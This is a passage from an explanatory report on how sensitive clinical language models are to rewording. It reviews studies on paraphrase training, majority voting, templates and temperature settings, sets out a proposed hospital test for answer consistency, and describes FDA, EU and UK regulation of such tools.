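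The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors for three of the patients. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

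The trial suggests that physicians can adjust their reliance when they are shown which answers to doubt. It is weak evidence about how they respond to inconsistency, because they saw a score instead of two conflicting texts. They also received the general and case-specific cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The other models may have detected the errors easily because the researchers had deliberately inserted them into one model's advice. When several models make the same mistake on their own, the traffic light could be green for a wrong answer.

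### Why consistent answers do not prove that a model is right

It is tempting to treat repetition as a test and trust an answer that comes back the same. This works less well than it seems. Suppose a model always answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, always answers 10% incorrectly, and in effect tosses a coin on the last 10%. A single answer is correct 85% of the time. If the clinician asks every question twice, these are the results for 1,000 questions:

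| Type of question | Both answers right | Both answers wrong | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (800) | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong (100) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Coin toss (100) | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 825 | 125 | 50 |

The two answers agree on 950 questions, and 825 of these pairs are right, or 87%. Agreement is therefore a poor way to confirm an answer, since it raises the clinician's justified confidence by only two percentage points. Asking many more times would eventually identify all the coin tosses, but the model would still be right on only 800 of the remaining 900 questions, or 89%. Disagreement is much more informative. It lowers the chance that a given answer is right from 85% to 50%, which makes asking twice a reasonable way to find doubtful answers.

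Making a model consistent doesn't necessarily reduce the number of patients who receive wrong advice. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of answering any case wrongly each time it is run, and another always answers the same 10% of cases wrongly and the rest correctly. Each gives wrong advice to about 100 of 1,000 patients. The first model's errors are spread by chance, but the second's all fall on certain patients, perhaps those with a rare disease or an unusual combination of drugs. Two doctors who separately ask the second model about such a patient will get the same wrong answer, and may take their agreement as confirmation.

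Reproducible errors give the consistent model one clear safety advantage. A tester who finds an error can show it to the developer, correct it and check that the correction worked. The inconsistent model may pass a test and still get the next patient's answer wrong. A hospital that wants to rely on a model needs separate evidence of its accuracy and its consistency.

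## Reducing the variation and testing for it before use

Developers can make a model less sensitive to wording by training it on reworded cases. A hospital can also keep answers consistent by sending every request in one fixed wording, but the model remains sensitive, and its answers may change when somebody edits that wording. Using one wording can still be worthwhile because it is much easier to test than hundreds. Other remedies leave the variation in place and either help readers catch harmful differences or fill in facts that a patient left out.

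### Training on paraphrases

The most direct way to reduce this variation is to train a model on several wordings of each case, all with the same correct answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RetiJev* with small models for eye care. Instead of writing text, these models give each option in a fixed list a probability, and the software picks the most probable one.

In a pilot, a model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to apply published grading rules for diabetic eye disease, macular degeneration and thyroid eye disease. A program made up the findings, such as the number of haemorrhages in each part of the retina, and calculated the correct grade. An LLM then turned the findings into a clinical note. The same LLM extracted the findings from the note, and the researchers kept only notes for which every required value exactly matched the original.

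The researchers trained one version of the model on standard notes only and another on the same notes plus a paraphrase of each. A paraphrase might spell out the numbers or describe the left eye first. The table shows the accuracy of both versions and of two larger systems without this training.

| Test notes | Trained on standard notes | Trained on standard and paraphrased notes | Qwen3.8 27B | Jev 1.13 |
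|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 99.9% | 87.2% | 92.7% |
| Paraphrased by the same LLM | 83.0% | 99.5% | 84.7% | 93.1% |
| Paraphrased by a different LLM | 78.1% | 97.4% | 83.3% | 92.0% |

The model trained on standard notes lost 21.5 percentage points of accuracy when a different LLM wrote the notes, while the two general systems lost 3.9 and 0.7. The larger drop therefore came largely from narrow training, and more varied training removed most of it. A hospital that trained and tested a model only on notes in its own style would see accuracy near 100% and miss the problem.

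With paraphrases added, the model was accurate enough that its answers to standard notes and to notes from the other LLM could have differed in at most about 2.7% of cases.

However, the task was narrow, since the model applied explicit rules to synthetic notes. The "unseen writer" was another LLM, not a doctor. The version trained on paraphrases also saw twice as many notes, so some of its advantage may come from the extra text. The pilot gives little reason to expect the same gain for free-text advice or summaries.

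For broader clinical decisions, Liu and colleagues added a penalty for inconsistency. During training, the software keeps a running average $\bar{p}$ of the probabilities the model has given the options under different wordings. It then penalises the current probabilities $p$ for departing from that average:

$$\ell = \sum_i \bar{p}_i \log\frac{\bar{p}_i}{p_i}$$

The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Adding it raised accuracy on unfamiliar clinical decisions from 79.7% to 80.3%. Accuracy on unfamiliar diagnoses rose from 65.9% to 68.9%, or five more correct answers out of 164. Liu and colleagues interpret these gains as greater robustness, but for this comparison they report accuracy and calibration, not how many answers changed between wordings.

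*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes retraining a small part of MedGemma 4B, in layers 15 to 19, to give the same answer to reworded questions such as "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" The share of yes-or-no answers that changed with rewording fell by 69.6%. This is a relative reduction, so a model that had changed 10% of its answers would still change about 3%.

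The training rewarded correct answers as well as consistent ones. Without the reward for correctness, a model could learn to answer "yes" to every question, which would be consistent but useless.

### Combining several answers

Self-consistency requires no retraining. The software runs the same prompt several times and returns the most common answer. This reduces variation between runs, but it can increase the effect of wording. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the model recommended amlodipine in 52% of runs with the doctor's first wording and 47% with the second. A majority vote of 101 runs would return amlodipine about 66% of the time with the first wording and 27% with the second. With enough runs, the vote would nearly always return amlodipine for the first wording and lisinopril for the second, as temperature zero does.

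The gains in accuracy and safety from voting also seem small. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared voting with single answers at temperature zero in eight models, each under three conditions. On average, voting changed every measure by less than half a percentage point. Supplying the models with curated evidence helped much more.

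Voting can also hide a close vote. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes software that assigns US billing codes to medical visits. The software runs a language model several times in parallel and takes a separate vote on each element of the code. If three runs give level 2, three give level 4 and one gives level 1, the software picks level 2 because it comes first in the sorted list. A fixed rule for breaking ties may be acceptable for billing, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know that the vote was split.

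Agreement between models is even weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models can see one another's answers. In the system examined in *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), several models answer a medical question, then read the earlier answers ranked by confidence and answer again. Their prompt instructs them to reduce uncertainty. According to the paper, models given this instruction will converge on wrong answers as readily as on right ones.

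To reduce the effect of wording, the software has to vary the wording between runs. For example, it could write ten paraphrases of a doctor's question, answer each one and return the most common answer. Two doctors who phrase the same question differently would then get the same result more often, because their results would be based on a similar range of wordings. This method takes at least ten times as much computing, and a paraphrase may lose a fact or repeat any slant in the original question.

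Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PathLang*, tested a related method on nine models that match images of tissue with written diagnoses. Such a model converts the image and each possible diagnosis into vectors, then picks the diagnosis whose vector is closest to the image's. Pathologists checked nine descriptions of each diagnosis, ranging from the single word "Metastasis" to one in the style of a pathology report. The researchers averaged the vectors of up to nine descriptions of each diagnosis and compared the resulting accuracy with that from one description picked at random.

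Averaging the descriptions had mixed results. On slides of lymph nodes, averaging all nine raised the accuracy of one model, MUSK, from 27% to 60%, but lowered that of another, PathGen-CLIP, from 30% to 8%. Eight of the nine models improved on brain tumours, and seven got worse on colon polyps. Cheng and colleagues explain that averaging helps when a model does badly with most single descriptions, and lowers accuracy when weak descriptions dilute a good one.

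They conclude that combining prompts "reduces but does not eliminate" the fragility. Their accuracy figures better support the weaker conclusion that combining prompts helps some models and harms others. Averaging all nine descriptions also produces one fixed vector for each diagnosis, so the choice of description can no longer affect the answer, however poorly the model handles any of them. These models don't generate text, so taking a vote over a chatbot's answers might work better or worse.

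### Learned prompt vectors

In an older method called SPeC, Chuang and colleagues tried to make summaries vary less without retraining the model that writes them. They added a "soft prompt" to each instruction, which is a vector that training can adjust freely rather than words that somebody chose. A separate program produced this vector from a fixed phrase about describing an examination. Training adjusted the program so that the report, instruction and soft prompt together had a representation close to that of the report alone. The instruction's exact wording should then matter less.

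Across the ten prompts described earlier, SPeC reduced the standard deviation of the ROUGE scores by 10.8% to 43.1%, depending on the model and the type of score. The spread was already small before this reduction. For Flan-T5, the standard deviation of ROUGE-1 fell from 0.0081 to 0.0050, while the average stayed almost the same.

SPeC made the word-overlap scores more alike, but the summaries still disagreed on a clinical fact in the earlier example. The original report described mild, unchanged fluid in a patient's lungs. With SPeC, two of three prompts gave summaries that reported this correctly, but the third summary described the fluid as "slightly improved compared to the prior exam". A doctor might respond differently to a patient who is getting better.

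### Templates, set fields and temperature zero

A template removes differences between clinicians' instructions by giving the model the same instructions every time. Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, describe how UW Health in Wisconsin chose a template for GPT-4's draft replies to patients. ChatGPT wrote 20 paraphrases of an initial prompt. The team kept the five with the lowest perplexity, meaning their text was the most predictable to a language model, and added examples of good replies. They then chose the version whose drafts were closest to reference replies by cosine similarity, which can be high even when a draft reverses a fact.

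After the prompt changed, the share of drafts that physicians marked with a thumbs-down fell from 12.0% to 8.2%. But the share of drafts that the 27 physicians used also fell, from 20% to 15%. The study compared two periods without a control group, and the new prompt added examples as well as new wording, so the results don't show that the wording alone caused either drop.

The template did not make the drafts repeatable either. Patients still wrote in their own words, and the hospital could not change the model's temperature, which Epic, the maker of the record system, had fixed at 1.

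Fixed fields for the drug, dose and urgency make differences between answers easier to find, and Asgari and colleagues got their lowest omission rate with them. But the model can still fill a field differently when the input is reworded, as Harada found with management advice in a fixed format.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces run-to-run variation but, as the amlodipine example showed, doesn't remove sensitivity to wording. It also makes a near-tie harder to notice, since a doctor who repeats the question will probably see the same recommendation again.

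### Source links and clarifying questions

Software can link each sentence of a summary to the note it came from. The summaries still vary, but a doctor who reads "pneumonia" can open the note and find "possible pneumonia". Links help much less with omissions. Every sentence in the reassuring summary of the 82-year-old woman would have a valid link, but none would lead to her two earlier falls. The software could also highlight the parts of the record that the summary did not use. This would show the falls, along with a lot of text that the summary was right to leave out.

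Small and colleagues tested the NYU tool before it gained such links, so their study can't show whether the links would have helped the residents catch more errors.

Clarifying questions help when two messages differ in their facts rather than only their wording. If GPT-4o had asked the two people who described the same invented headache how quickly the pain reached its worst, both could have answered that it came on suddenly, giving the model the same vital fact in each conversation. The model must still ask the right question and respond correctly to the answer. A model that is sensitive to wording may also ask different questions of two patients who describe the same symptoms differently.

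### A test a hospital could run

A hospital can measure how much a product's answers vary before anyone relies on them. It should test the complete product, including the template and settings, because a result for the model alone may not apply. The following test suits a tool that gives treatment advice:

1. Doctors choose 100 cases from the hospital's own work, including emergencies and close decisions, and agree which plans would be acceptable for each.
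2. The team prepares ten paraphrases of each question and has clinicians check them. In the study by Alkaeed and colleagues, 88% of candidates survived the checks, so the team would need to write about 1,140 to end up with 1,000.
3. The team runs the original and its ten paraphrases three times each, always in a new conversation. This gives 100 × 11 × 3 = 3,300 answers.
4. Two clinicians, who don't know which wording produced which answer, independently class every answer by its effect on care. A third settles disagreements.
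5. The hospital compares the result with a limit that it set before the test.

Reading 3,300 answers at one minute each would take each clinician 55 hours. Software could save time by grouping answers with the same drug, dose, urgency and conditions. The clinicians would then classify one answer from each group and check a sample to make sure the grouping was right.

Testers need to compare the answers with acceptable plans as well as with one another, because a model can be consistently wrong, as Gemma 2 often was in Hariprasad's test. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently were also more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after accounting for their benchmark scores.

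Here is an invented set of results:

| Effect on care | Answers | Cases with at least one such answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred plan | 2,970 (90.0%) | 98 |
| Acceptable alternative | 264 (8.0%) | 31 |
| Worse care, but no serious danger | 60 (1.8%) | 9 |
| Possible serious harm | 6 (0.2%) | 2 |

If the hospital wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar cases would produce a seriously harmful answer in this test, it can accept at most one such case in 100. This is because one case is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%, and two with up to 6.2%. The product therefore fails, although 99.8% of its answers posed no serious danger.

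The 33 answers to one case are not independent, so the hospital can't treat the test as 3,300 separate trials. To set a stricter limit, it needs more cases rather than more repeats. If none of 300 cases produced a seriously harmful answer, the upper limit would fall to 1%.

The repeats help to find the cause of a failure. Suppose the three harmful answers in the first failed case all came from the three runs of a single paraphrase in lay language. If three harmful answers were distributed at random among the 33, they would all have the same wording of the question only about 0.2% of the time. The wording is therefore the likely cause, and paraphrase training might help.

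In the second case, suppose the three harmful answers came from three different wordings. Chance alone would produce this pattern 82% of the time, so there is no sign that wording was responsible. Majority voting would probably suppress these answers, because most runs of each wording were safe.

Three repeats can still miss rare failures. If only one wording is dangerous, and it produces a harmful answer in 10% of runs, three runs of that wording have only a 27% chance of producing one.

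To test a summarising tool, the team would reword the instruction, leave the record unchanged and have clinicians classify any omissions or changes in certainty that affect the next step in care. For either kind of tool, the hospital should repeat the test when the model or template changes. If the hospital edits a template to fix failures, it needs new cases for the next test, because good results on the old cases could mean only that the template now fits those cases.

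### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The agency published the guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January.

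Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a diagnostic test (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must work with medical information, and it must support health professionals rather than patients. Professionals must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software (Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance*, 2026).

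Whether a summarising tool is exempt therefore depends on what it does and who reads the result. The FDA notes that "clinical decision support" is used to describe many tools, including patient summaries, but calling a tool this doesn't determine whether it is a device. A tool that condenses written notes for a doctor who can open the originals will probably meet the criteria, but one that interprets an X-ray image will not. Carey writes in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the new guidance could allow wider use of LLMs in radiology, and that one of the FDA's examples is software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings for a clinician to finalise.

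None of the four criteria requires a paraphrase test. In 2024, before the new guidance, Katherine Goodman called for similar tests. EHRIntelligence reports that she wanted standards for summaries to include stress tests for sycophancy and for small errors that matter clinically. She also argued that asking an LLM to summarise a patient's history "relevant to the risk of heart failure" makes it function as a medical device.

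In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to remain so throughout their life. It does not require a system to give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question, or prescribe a paraphrase test, although rewording questions would be a sensible way to check robustness.

The Act as adopted in 2024 counts emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need outside certification. A simple summarising tool may fall into neither group. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

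UK guidance concentrates on AI scribes, which record consultations and draft notes. Burges Salmon's *AI enabled ambient scribing in healthcare new guidance* describes an earlier position that a scribe could be a medical device if it used generative AI to summarise. The device regulator, the MHRA, has since issued its own guidance for Great Britain, as Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology* reports. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* explains that scribes count as devices if their makers intend them to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, takes the MHRA's position into account.

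HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) lists what NHSE expected of hospitals in the first version of the guidance, including a clinical safety officer, a data protection assessment and documents under DCB0160, the NHS standard for managing the clinical risks of health software. The list does not include a paraphrase test, but DCB0160 requires hospitals to keep a hazard log. A safety officer could enter "the note changes when the template is reworded" in that log, with the test results as evidence of how serious the hazard is.
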